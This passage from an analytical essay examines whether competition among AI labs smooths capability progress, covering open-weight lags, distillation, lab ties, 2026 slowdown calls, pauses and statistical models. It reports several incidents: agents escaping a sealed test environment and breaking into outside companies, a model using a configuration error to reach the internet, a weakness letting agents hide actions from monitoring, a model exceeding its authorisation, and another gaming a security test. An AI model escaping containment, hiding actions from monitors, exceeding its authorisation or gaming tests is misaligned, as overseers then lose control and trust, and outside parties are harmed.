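All of these lags look backward, measuring how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now, so they are poor at detecting jumps. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 100, a level the leaders passed four months ago, and tomorrow a leader goes from 110 to 200. The backward-looking lag will still be four months, though the gap will have grown from 10 points to 100. A forward-looking lag, the time until followers reach today's best score, would register the change, but it has to be forecast. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a powerful Claude model,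 only to selected organisations. In July scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match it about 11 months after its launch, roughly twice Kimi K3's backward-looking lag on the same index.

The forecast may have been too pessimistic. scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview was about level with the later Claude Fable 5 on the ECI. On Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken Fable 5 by November, seven months after Mythos Preview appeared. But Raschka used an Artificial Analysis index, where Moonshot has tended to look better.

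### Scores that flatter followers

A developer can train its model on material that resembles the public benchmarks people quote, which raises the model's scores faster than its general ability. Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and thinks heavier training towards the public ones is a plausible reason. Its *Open-weight models* puts open-weight models about seven months behind in September 2026 on one of Epoch's own tests, which asks models to reason about photographs of half-built furniture.

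Memorised answers can also make test results misleading. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so its finding is a reason to distrust such tests generally, but it is little evidence of whether followers gain more from them than leaders do.

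Followers can also train their own models on a leading model's answers to a large number of questions, a technique loosely called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives results from an undisputed case, in which DeepSeek used its own model, R1, to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. R1 scored 97.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 71.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The smallest of these models, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on MATH, which alone would suggest it was close behind R1, but only 33.8% on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would earn about 25%.

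Larger student models lost much less. Epoch tentatively guesses that learning from a leader's outputs lets a follower use several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less, which is about the gap it has to close. So some of the catching up is real. But a follower can't get ahead of the leader this way, because it needs the leader's model first.

### From o1 to R1 in 130 days

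OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. A reasoning model is trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good results), but withheld the details and hid the model's full reasoning from users.

DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview, it released R1's parameters and a paper explaining how it had trained the model. Epoch estimates that R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. Several other labs also released reasoning models within months.

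The method spread quickly partly because it was an extra stage of training on top of an existing model. DeepSeek had published a reinforcement learning technique for mathematics in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, and had finished a suitable base model, V3, that December. GPT-4's advantage came more from a very large training run, and open-weight developers needed over a year to match it on WeirdML. Developers seem to copy a good method faster than they match scale, although this is based on only two cases.

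Judging by DeepSeek's earlier work, its researchers may have been heading towards a reasoning model before OpenAI showed that one would work. If so, R1 was partly an independent discovery, and DeepSeek might have got there first if OpenAI had been slower. That would be stronger evidence that competition smooths progress than fast copying would be. Public evidence doesn't settle how much DeepSeek learned from o1.

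R1 also may not have fully caught up. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration, but they consider the open-weight models of mid-2026 much more useful.

### Shorter leads and smaller steps

The size of a jump depends only on the records, their dates and the earlier rate of progress, so a follower that never sets a record doesn't affect it. The jump is the same size whether the follower matches the new record a week later or five years later, though matching it sooner shortens the lead.

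Mythos Preview is a recent example. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks and puts the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch is less sure that Mythos Preview is much better than earlier models at finding flaws.

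Several capable open-weight developers were working on the same skills at the time, and by AISI's figures they were catching up. They didn't prevent the jump, but they shortened the lead. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. In Anthropic's own tests, it built complete attacks on Google Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). On that one benchmark, open-weight developers nearly caught up in less than five months. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since 24 February, so the company's own head start was about six weeks longer.

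Z.ai says it reached this level without training a new base model. According to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, it trained the base of GLM-5.2 for longer on more varied tasks. Z.ai's own figures, which nobody had verified, still put GLM-5.3 well behind Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5, at building attacks.

A short lead is still better for everyone else than a long one. If one lab can break into systems that others can't defend, a five-month lead is much less dangerous than a five-year lead, and it gives the lab less time to use its advantage to build the next one. But governments and security teams who hope to see a dangerous ability coming need AI to advance in smaller steps, and the lag figures give them no reason to expect that.

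### Can followers shrink the step as well?

A follower can shrink a leader's jump by making the advance first. Followers have some reason to look where leaders don't. Epoch points out that a lab short of computing power has to be efficient and may try risky ideas that would save a lot of it, while a lab with an enormous training run in progress tends to stick to proven recipes because a failure costs much more. In the earlier example with 20 possible directions for large bets, five labs that each tried two at random would leave about 12 untried in a given year. If six Chinese followers also tried two each, about six would go untried.

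A follower's research bet is probably less informative than a leader's when the follower has a tenth of the computing power. The record so far is not encouraging either. Epoch found that every model at the frontier of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 came from the United States. It also notes that companies with a lot of computing power produced many of the most important innovations, including modern language models built on the transformer and the first reasoning models.

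Followers also publish methods that leaders can use. In 2024, for example, DeepSeek published multi-head latent attention and GRPO. Multi-head latent attention compresses the data a model stores about the text it has already processed, so the model needs less memory to handle a long document. GRPO is a reinforcement learning technique that has the model answer the same question several times and rewards each answer according to how it compares with the others. Earlier methods needed a second network to judge the answers.

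At least one leader paid attention. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in January 2025 that DeepSeek had made advances that Meta hoped to implement in its own systems. Closed labs rarely say what goes into their models, so outsiders can't tell how much they have adopted from open developers. When a leader does adopt a published method, its rivals can adopt it too, so none of them can build up a private stock of such gains. This smooths progress, but only for the methods that followers choose to publish, and the effect may weaken if they stop publishing. Epoch reported in April 2026 that Alibaba was showing signs of moving towards closed releases.

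The third way is commercial pressure. DeepSeek's release of R1 may have persuaded OpenAI to offer its new reasoning model, o3-mini, to people who weren't paying, but there is no sign that it changed the launch date. A week after R1 came out, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", and o3-mini launched four days later. But he had already said on 17 January, three days before R1, that o3-mini would come out in about two weeks, and it did.

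Earlier releases would matter if a lab's private progress were running ahead of the public trend. If competition forced a lab working at twice the usual pace to release after three months instead of a year, its first release would be three months ahead of the trend instead of twelve, and outsiders would learn nine months sooner that the lab had sped up.

In 2026, leading labs had reasons both to release new models quickly and to hold them back. Cheap open-weight models took routine work from the expensive ones. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's technology chief says they cost up to 50 times less for many such tasks. A leader whose older models lose customers this way has a reason to release better ones quickly. But Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public for safety reasons, and scaling01 suspects that labs had other strong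 models they had not released. If leaders worry that followers will train on their best model's answers, they have another reason to keep it private.

Fast copying might make steps larger. In Christiano's example, the investor in the $50 billion system has six months to earn the money back, at a bit more than $8 billion a month. If an open-weight copy appeared after four months and ended the profits, the investor would need to earn $12.5 billion a month, and might decide to wait for the larger system. Nothing like that had happened by late 2026. Anthropic's revenue kept growing while open-weight models improved, presumably because many customers want the best model and will pay for it.

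### Universities

Hundreds of universities have AI researchers, but limited computing power reduces how much they can smooth progress. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, found that academic-only teams had become rarer in the areas that need the most computing power, especially large general-purpose models, and that academics were turning to models that companies had already trained and released.

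In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) asked 50 researchers at 35 institutions what chips they could use. They typically had one to eight chips for days or weeks at a time. The team then tested such equipment and found it could do more than many academics had assumed. They estimated that four chips could train Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, in 18 days. That is less than half the chip time its developers used, which was 64 chips for three days.

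Newer figures show a wider gap. According to Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, companies produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, up from 60% in 2023, and the 2026 edition put their share for 2025 above 90%. In the 2025 edition, universities were still the largest source of the most-cited papers. Britain's Isambard-AI, a national supercomputer in Bristol that opened fully in July 2025, has 5,448 chips, each roughly comparable to an H100. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had about 320 times as much computing power at the end of that year, and researchers have to share Isambard's.

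Ideas from universities still reach the frontier. In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, published FlashAttention, which rearranges a central calculation in a transformer so that the chip moves less data to and from slow memory and gets the same result faster. PyTorch, which many labs use to build their models, has included it since 2023.

Another Stanford group published direct preference optimisation in 2023. Developers often improve a model by training it on pairs of answers, with the one people preferred marked. The usual method needed a second model to predict those preferences, which the Stanford method makes unnecessary. The group tested it on models of up to six billion parameters. A year later Meta used it on a Llama 3 model with 405 billion, nearly 70 times as many. Meta's engineers had to modify it, partly because it made some answers repetitive or end abruptly.

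Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training, came from outside both the universities and the big labs. Keller Jordan, an independent researcher, and his collaborators developed it in late 2024 while competing to train a very small language model as fast as possible. In February 2025, Moonshot reported that Muon, with two adjustments, needed about half the computing power of the standard rule. That July, Moonshot released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with a version of Muon that included one more fix, for an instability that appeared only at the larger size.

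Whether a result from a small test holds at larger scale depends on the idea. FlashAttention gives the same answer as the standard attention calculation at any size, so a test on one chip is nearly enough. Direct preference optimisation and Muon also worked at larger scale, but someone with a much larger budget had to find and fix their faults. In both cases, a company tried the idea because small tests had given encouraging results.

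Smooth progress is most at risk from ideas that look mediocre in small models but turn out to be very good in large ones, and universities are badly placed to catch them. Epoch notes that some innovations, including the transformer, save more computing power as training runs grow. A group that can afford only small runs would underrate such an idea. Pythia-1B took about $2 \times 10^{21}$ operations to train, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each word or piece of a word in the training text. Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is $6.6 \times 10^{25}$, over 30,000 times as many.

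Open-weight models help universities with the later stages of training. In January 2025 a team from Stanford and other institutions trained one of Alibaba's open models further on just 1,000 worked examples, and it beat o1-preview on competition mathematics. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. An academic group can now test ideas like this on a model that cost millions of dollars to build and is only months behind the frontier, but it still can't test new ways of building such a model from scratch. The Stanford team also depended on a leading lab, since the worked solutions came from one of Google's models.

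## Whether the leading labs act independently

Open-weight developers and universities rely heavily on models and ideas from the leading labs, so the search for large improvements rests mostly on five organisations: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. These five may not search independently. Labs that hire the same people, use the same chips and take money from the same investors will tend to try the same ideas and overlook the same ones. Something that makes one lab stop may also stop the others.

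The effective number of competitors is the number of completely independent labs that would search as widely as the real ones do. In the earlier example with 20 possible directions for large bets, five independent labs that each pick two at random try about eight directions a year. If the labs' choices overlapped so much that they tried only six, or 30% of the total, the effective number would be

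$$n = \frac{\ln(1 - 0.30)}{\ln(1 - 0.10)} \approx 3.4$$

The effective number of independent labs can also exceed five. If five labs deliberately avoided each other's projects, they would try ten directions, the same number that six or seven independent labs would be expected to cover. Nobody outside the labs can count directions this way, so any estimate has to be based on the connections between the labs.

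### Shared owners

The companies that sell computing power to the labs also own parts of them. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), describes three such arrangements, drawing on internal documents that the agency used its legal powers to collect. By then Microsoft had invested about $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had put $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion into Anthropic. All three investors also develop their own models, as the FTC noted when it released the report.

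These ties have multiplied since. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a funding round with $50 billion from Amazon, much of it conditional, and $30 billion from Nvidia. Nvidia also invested in xAI shortly before SpaceX bought that company. Google has owned several per cent of SpaceX since 2015, so the purchase gave Google a stake in a second rival lab. Microsoft and Amazon have now invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Nvidia has invested in three of the five leading labs.

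An investor with shares in two rivals gains less when one beats the other, so it has less reason to want them to compete hard. But to act on that, it needs some way to influence them. According to press reports cited by FTC staff, Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in November 2024 that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic, and in March 2025 that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but did not control it. Microsoft gave up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board in 2024. Earlier, one person had sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

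The contracts probably matter more than the shares. One effectively prevented a lab from releasing a new model to its own customers before the model was available on its partner's cloud. Some required the lab to give the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Terms like these can shift a release date, but they leave the lab free to choose its research.

An investment in a lab can also replace a company's own effort to develop AI. At one cloud company, executives agreed that it made no sense to spend twice on generative AI when they had already invested in a lab. But another cloud company saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. The FTC staff removed the companies' names to protect trade secrets. Their documents date from September 2024 or earlier, so these views may have changed.

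Other partnership terms spread knowledge between companies. Some partners placed engineers in each other's teams, and one company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. Another had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, claimed in 2023 that his company could carry on OpenAI's work by itself if OpenAI disappeared. This sharing may be unfair to cloud companies without a partner, but it helps keep progress smooth, because it is harder for either company to hold back a discovery for one large step when both know about it.

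### Shared chips

TSMC manufactures nearly all the advanced chips that the five labs use, whoever designed them. OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI train mostly on Nvidia's chips. Google trains on its own TPUs, and Anthropic uses a mixture of Google's, Amazon's and Nvidia's chips. When a faster generation of chips arrives, several labs get it within months of each other, which makes it hard for one of them to pull ahead through hardware alone.

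However, shared equipment encourages similar research. Labs are more likely to pursue ideas that run quickly on the chips they already own, and ideas that suit those chips poorly may find no well-funded backer. Google's TPU chips add some variety and are spreading quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google design and produce them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. Those chips were equivalent to 2 million Nvidia H100s, more than OpenAI's total stock at the end of 2025. But the variety is modest because TPUs and Nvidia's chips are built around the same kind of arithmetic.

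Shared suppliers also connect the labs' decisions. A war or an earthquake in Taiwan would hold back all five at once. Anthropic also depends directly on two of its rivals, renting data centres from SpaceXAI and buying chips that Google designs. Either company could make it much harder for Anthropic to start a large training run, although it would lose a very good customer.

### People who change labs

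*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter about slowing AI development, was signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including several who have moved between labs. John Schulman helped found OpenAI, moved to Anthropic and is now chief scientist of Thinking Machines. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI division, came from OpenAI, as did Jan Leike, who now works at Anthropic. Julian Schrittwieser, also at Anthropic, worked on AlphaGo at DeepMind. A group of former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic itself in 2021.

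Staff often move between the leading labs, and more in some directions than others. SignalFire, an American venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as the reverse. For DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was about eleven to one in Anthropic's favor. Companies in California can't stop people from joining a competitor, although they can sue over stolen documents. Some of DeepMind's staff in Britain reportedly have contracts that make them wait up to a year before joining a competitor.

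Researchers who change labs remember which experiments failed. Labs spend most of their R&D compute finding out what to train, so this knowledge could save a rival months of work, even if the researcher brings no files. These moves make sudden jumps less likely, because a lab that saves several improvements for one big release risks rivals learning about them when people leave. But the moves also make the labs think alike. If the senior researchers at five companies learned the field in the same two or three places, they probably agree about which ideas won't work, and they will sometimes all be wrong.

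The five leading labs are probably about as likely to find large improvements as three or four fully independent labs would be. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each have their own research leadership and years of private results, so each should count as nearly one independent lab. Meta and SpaceXAI were hiring heavily from the others and trying to catch up, which gave them reason to follow known methods, so each probably counts for less. This estimate is a judgement based on the ties described above, and someone who knew the labs' research plans might easily put the number at two or five.

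### Calls for a joint slowdown

A small group of labs can also agree to delay training or releasing models, which hundreds of developers could not do.

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody had the tools to slow everyone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask for an immediate pause. The signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's AI division, as well as the head of Anthropic and the company's head of research.

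Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would both be better off cooperating, but each does better by betraying the other. The letter came in the same month as a serious accident. OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. Sam Altman said afterwards that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to adapt.

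In September, Anthropic's chief executive made a more detailed proposal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and he feared that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

1. Independent evaluators would work inside each frontier lab with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this whatever the others did.
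2. Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The first step leaves each lab free to choose its own speed. The second would replace the labs' separate decisions with one. Amodei wrote that some forms of the second step would need government support because of legal obstacles.

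Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose SpaceX owns SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agreed that a slower pace was necessary. Nadella backed independent auditors but insisted that a handful of organisations must not control the technology.

Others suspected a commercial motive. David Sacks, who advises the US president on technology, called the plan an obvious attempt to capture the regulator, because large labs can afford compliance costs that would ruin small ones. If he is right, new rules could reduce the number of competitors even without a pause. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that a commercial race was dangerous but objected to the industry policing itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A general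 slowdown would tend to keep the leader in front, though that doesn't make Amodei's reasons false.

American competition law was a bigger obstacle to a coordinated slowdown than the critics were. AI companies asked Congress and regulators for an exemption that would allow one, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called the request "moat-digging" and suspected the companies of wanting protection from competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that officials have long encouraged companies to share technical warnings about cyberattacks, but that this doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate how fast they develop models or when they release them.

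By 21 September, a lawsuit had already accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI down at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). This is an allegation, and public statements of support for an essay are very different from a secret deal. Altman had already argued that the labs could start on shared safety standards without waiting for an exemption.

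### The White House accord

On 29 September the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which include all five leading labs and the main supplier of their chips, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is a single page of voluntary commitments with no enforcement mechanism. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its four layers of checks. Each company monitors its models during training and use, has an internal team test that monitoring, hires outside auditors, and has a committee of independent directors make sure that problems get fixed.

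None of the four layers limits the size of a training run or the date of a release, and the accord wasn't a joint pause. It could still make the labs' decisions more alike if their auditors began applying the same standards, because a fault that one auditor considered unacceptable might then stop several companies at once.

The signatories met officials again on 3 December and agreed to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards in place a month later, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

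Two of the signatories had asked for much more by then. On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, which called for laws on audits and risk assessments, and for government power to block training or releases. He also wanted labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with each lab proving its safeguards before passing the next threshold. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article, notes that no new laws had passed in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay.

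### OpenAI and Anthropic wait on their own

While the labs discussed a common limit, two of them held back separately. OpenAI paused some training of its most capable models for a little over two weeks in the summer, and delayed its largest planned run for longer. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its best models again, had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments, and repaired the weaknesses they found. Training resumed on 1 October, eleven days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

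The checking was evidently necessary, because evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, had found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

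Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October public release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Anthropic's delay was longer, at least six weeks. It moved the start of pre-training for its next model (the first and most expensive stage) from November to January, while smaller research continued. Amodei said that the company wanted stronger safeguards first and that no accident had prompted the delay. The company moved dozens of engineers from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

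These decisions weaken a premise of the competition argument, that each developer takes an improvement as soon as it can. OpenAI had close rivals and still decided not to sell a better model. But the decisions also show that the two companies set their own timetables in 2026. Both were responding to the same fears, and they called for regulation within hours of each other on 30 November. Yet each gave its own reasons for waiting, and no public evidence shows that either waited because the other had promised to.

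### What a pause might store up

During a pause in training, new chips keep arriving, researchers keep testing ideas on small models, and investors may keep providing money. The longer the labs wait, the more of these resources they can put into the first large run afterwards, so a pause meant to make AI safer might end in a sudden jump. Christiano warns of a similar effect from a long period of unwillingness to use AI.

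Whether that step is a jump depends on what the labs do with the savings. Suppose the record stands at 100 and has been rising by 10 points a year, and every lab stops for two years. If the first new model scores 120, it is not a jump, because it only returns progress to the old trend. A two-year jump would require a score of 140. The labs might reach that score by putting an unusually large share of their chips into the first run, or by combining many ideas they had tested separately during the pause.

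A gap of zero from the trend is not very reassuring, because a model can be on trend and still arrive without the warning that intermediate models would have given. A government that had spent two years looking at models around 100 would have to deal with one at 120 without having seen 105, 110 or 115.

The reward for breaking an agreed pause also grows over time. A lab that cheats in the first week gains a week's progress. After two years, it can gain all the progress that built up during the pause, and the others would need months to train a comparable model, even if they started the day they found out. With only five labs, the agreement may be easier to monitor, but a single defector would make up a fifth of the field.

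The labs' small number and shared suppliers could also make a long pause enforceable. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the industry's dependence on large amounts of computing power from one supply chain as a source of leverage. The main concern it raises about international restraint is that many versions would concentrate power and centralise AI development. That could also make progress less smooth, since a single authorised project would have no competitors to take the small gains first.

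The simplest good reply to the stored-gains argument is that the pauses of 2026 were short. At scaling01's estimated rate of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, eleven days of progress is less than half a point and six weeks is about 1.6 points. In September the gap between the best OpenAI model and the best Anthropic model was 2 points. Even if each lab had saved all the gains from its pause and released them at once, outsiders would have had trouble telling the result from an ordinary release.

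Competitors also kept going. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, shortly before Anthropic announced its delay. Neither company had signed the accord. If the best open-weight models are four to six months behind, a pause by the American labs alone can accumulate gains for about that long before followers catch up to where the leaders stopped. After that, the followers would set new records themselves if they could keep up their pace without a leader to learn from, which is far from certain.

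The size of a jump also depends on how restraint ends. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers may build AIs above a chosen level of capability. Regulators could then raise the level gradually, and OpenAI's proposed thresholds would work similarly. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days would let some progress accumulate, but not much. If a lab normally starts a new generation every six months, the wait would stretch the cycle to eight or nine. If chips and ideas kept arriving at the same rate, each step would be a third to a half larger than it is now. That is two or three extra months of progress, far less than two years' worth.

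This works only if the rules last. If a government suddenly repealed a strict limit, the gains that had built up under it would arrive all at once. Amodei said that smaller research continued at Anthropic and would make up for part of the delay, which is a mild example of the expected buildup.

The 2026 pauses therefore provide little evidence about what would happen after a long one. They provide some evidence that a short pause by one lab is safe in this respect, because rivals keep advancing the frontier in the meantime and the savings are small. The leading labs have not yet all paused together for a year or more, which is the case that worries people.

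### Models that stay inside the lab

A lab can keep making progress after it stops releasing models. Its staff then use models with abilities that outsiders haven't seen, and the public record understates how far AI has advanced. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview to themselves for about six weeks, and GPT-6.1 Astra was an internal model when OpenAI shelved its release.

According to Axios reporting reprinted by Ya Libnan, by November many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought that their companies' most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule. On the same day, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, and the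 White House said that the recent discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. But outsiders learned that the models could do this only because Anthropic chose to publish a result.

The best internal models were probably several months ahead of the best public ones at the end of 2026, though the evidence is limited to a few cases and some anonymous opinions. At scaling01's rate, a four-month lead would be about 5 points on the Epoch index, more than the visible gap between the two strongest labs in September. Ranking the labs by their public models could therefore easily give the wrong order.

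As in the secrecy argument of 2021, a hidden lead produces a jump only if work inside the lab has sped up. Amodei claims it has. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. This shows how heavily they rely on AI, but their use of agents can grow much faster than the research it helps with, particularly when most of the work still has to wait for experiments to finish.

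Competition gives less protection against sudden jumps in unreleased models than in public ones, since customers can't push a lab to release a model they don't know about. If two of the strongest labs decide that their best models are too dangerous to sell, publicly known capabilities could stay flat for months while both labs continue to advance. A third lab might pressure them to release their models by releasing a comparable one, if it is close enough behind and less worried about the danger.

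Embedded evaluators could narrow the gap in knowledge, because they would see internal models before release. METR and Redwood's work at OpenAI was a pilot of such a review. A June 2026 order, described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), also lets the American government examine frontier models before release if the companies volunteer them. Neither arrangement requires anyone to publish how capable an unreleased model is. An evaluator might therefore know that a lab is a year ahead of the public trend while everyone else, including rival labs, is still planning around the latest released model.

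## How many rivals it takes to smooth progress

The five leading labs may search about as widely as three or four independent ones, and whether that is enough to smooth progress depends on how labs improve. In a small model where all labs improve along the same curve, the first few rivals provide nearly all the smoothing. In another, where improvement depends on luck, twenty labs might smooth progress no better than two.

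### One shared curve

Suppose every lab improves along the same line, at 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is close to the recent pace. The labs buy similar chips, read the same papers and hire from one another, so at any moment their best models are equally good. Each lab releases a model every six months, and the release dates are evenly spaced. With *n* labs, each release raises the record by

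$$\frac{15 \times 0.5}{n} = \frac{7.5}{n} \text{ points}$$

With one lab, the record moves in steps of 7.5 points. The steps are 2.5 points with three labs, 1.5 with five and 0.75 with ten. Adding a second lab shortens the step by 3.75 points and adding a third shortens it by another 1.25, but adding a tenth shortens it by less than 0.1. If two of five labs dropped out, each step would grow by one point, or about 24 days of progress. Even going from fifty labs to five would add only 1.35 points, a little over a month.

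None of these steps is a jump. The lone lab gains 7.5 points after six months, exactly what the trend predicted, so the formula gives zero. Just before a release, though, the public record is six months old with one lab and about five weeks old with five. If AI works like this, having few labs gives outsiders less warning but doesn't produce jumps.

Evenly spaced releases are the most favourable case. If each lab picked its date in the six-month cycle at random, some releases would bunch together and leave long gaps elsewhere. The longest gap in a cycle would average

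$$\frac{6}{n}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\right) \text{ months}$$

If each lab releases one model every six months at a random time, the longest gap between releases in a cycle averages 3.7 months with three labs, 2.7 with five and 1.8 with ten. With five labs, the largest step in a typical cycle would therefore be about 3.4 points, compared with 1.5 if releases were evenly spaced. Real releases are probably more bunched than this, because new chips reach several labs at about the same time. If all five labs released in the same week, the record would rise no more smoothly than with one lab.

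Followers rarely smooth progress in this model. A developer four months behind the curve can set a record only if no leader has released anything for more than four months. That never happens with two or more evenly spaced leaders, but it could with one. A follower that released five months after a single leader's last model would beat it by 1.25 points, and the leader's next step would shrink from 7.5 points to 6.25. The best open-weight models are about four months behind by Epoch AI's looser measure, so they would start to smooth the record only if the frontier shrank to one lab.

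### Luck in discovery

The shared curve does not account for luck. Suppose instead that each lab makes one large research bet per round, and the size of the result is random. The leading lab is then ahead by the gap between the best and second-best results. Adding labs may shrink this gap, leave it unchanged or widen it, depending on how common very large results are.

In a simple model, each lab climbs a ladder, with some chance of having to stop at every rung. The last lab still climbing wins, and the gap between it and the runner-up is the distance it climbs alone.

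If results have a ceiling, the chance of stopping rises as a lab nears it. The simplest example is a uniform distribution, where a result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The results of *n* labs divide that range into *n* + 1 pieces that are equal on average. The gap between the top two results is one of these pieces, so its expected size is 1/(*n* + 1). With more labs, more results fall close together just under the ceiling.

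Suppose labs' results are independent draws from the same exponential distribution. Adding labs raises the second-best result, but in this distribution a result that passes any given level exceeds it by the same amount on average. The expected gap between the best and second-best results therefore equals the average result of a single lab, whether there are two labs or two hundred.

In a Pareto distribution, a lab becomes less likely to stop as it climbs higher. The earlier model of lumpiness used this distribution, and here its exponent *a* is 2 and the smallest result is 1. The chance that a result exceeds *x* is then $1/x^2$, so a lab that has reached 10 is as likely to reach 20 as a lab at 1 is to reach 2. With more labs, the last rival tends to stop at a higher point and the winner tends to climb further from there, so the expected gap between the winner and the runner-up grows.

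| Labs | Uniform, from 0 to 1 | Exponential, average 1 | Pareto, exponent 2, minimum 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

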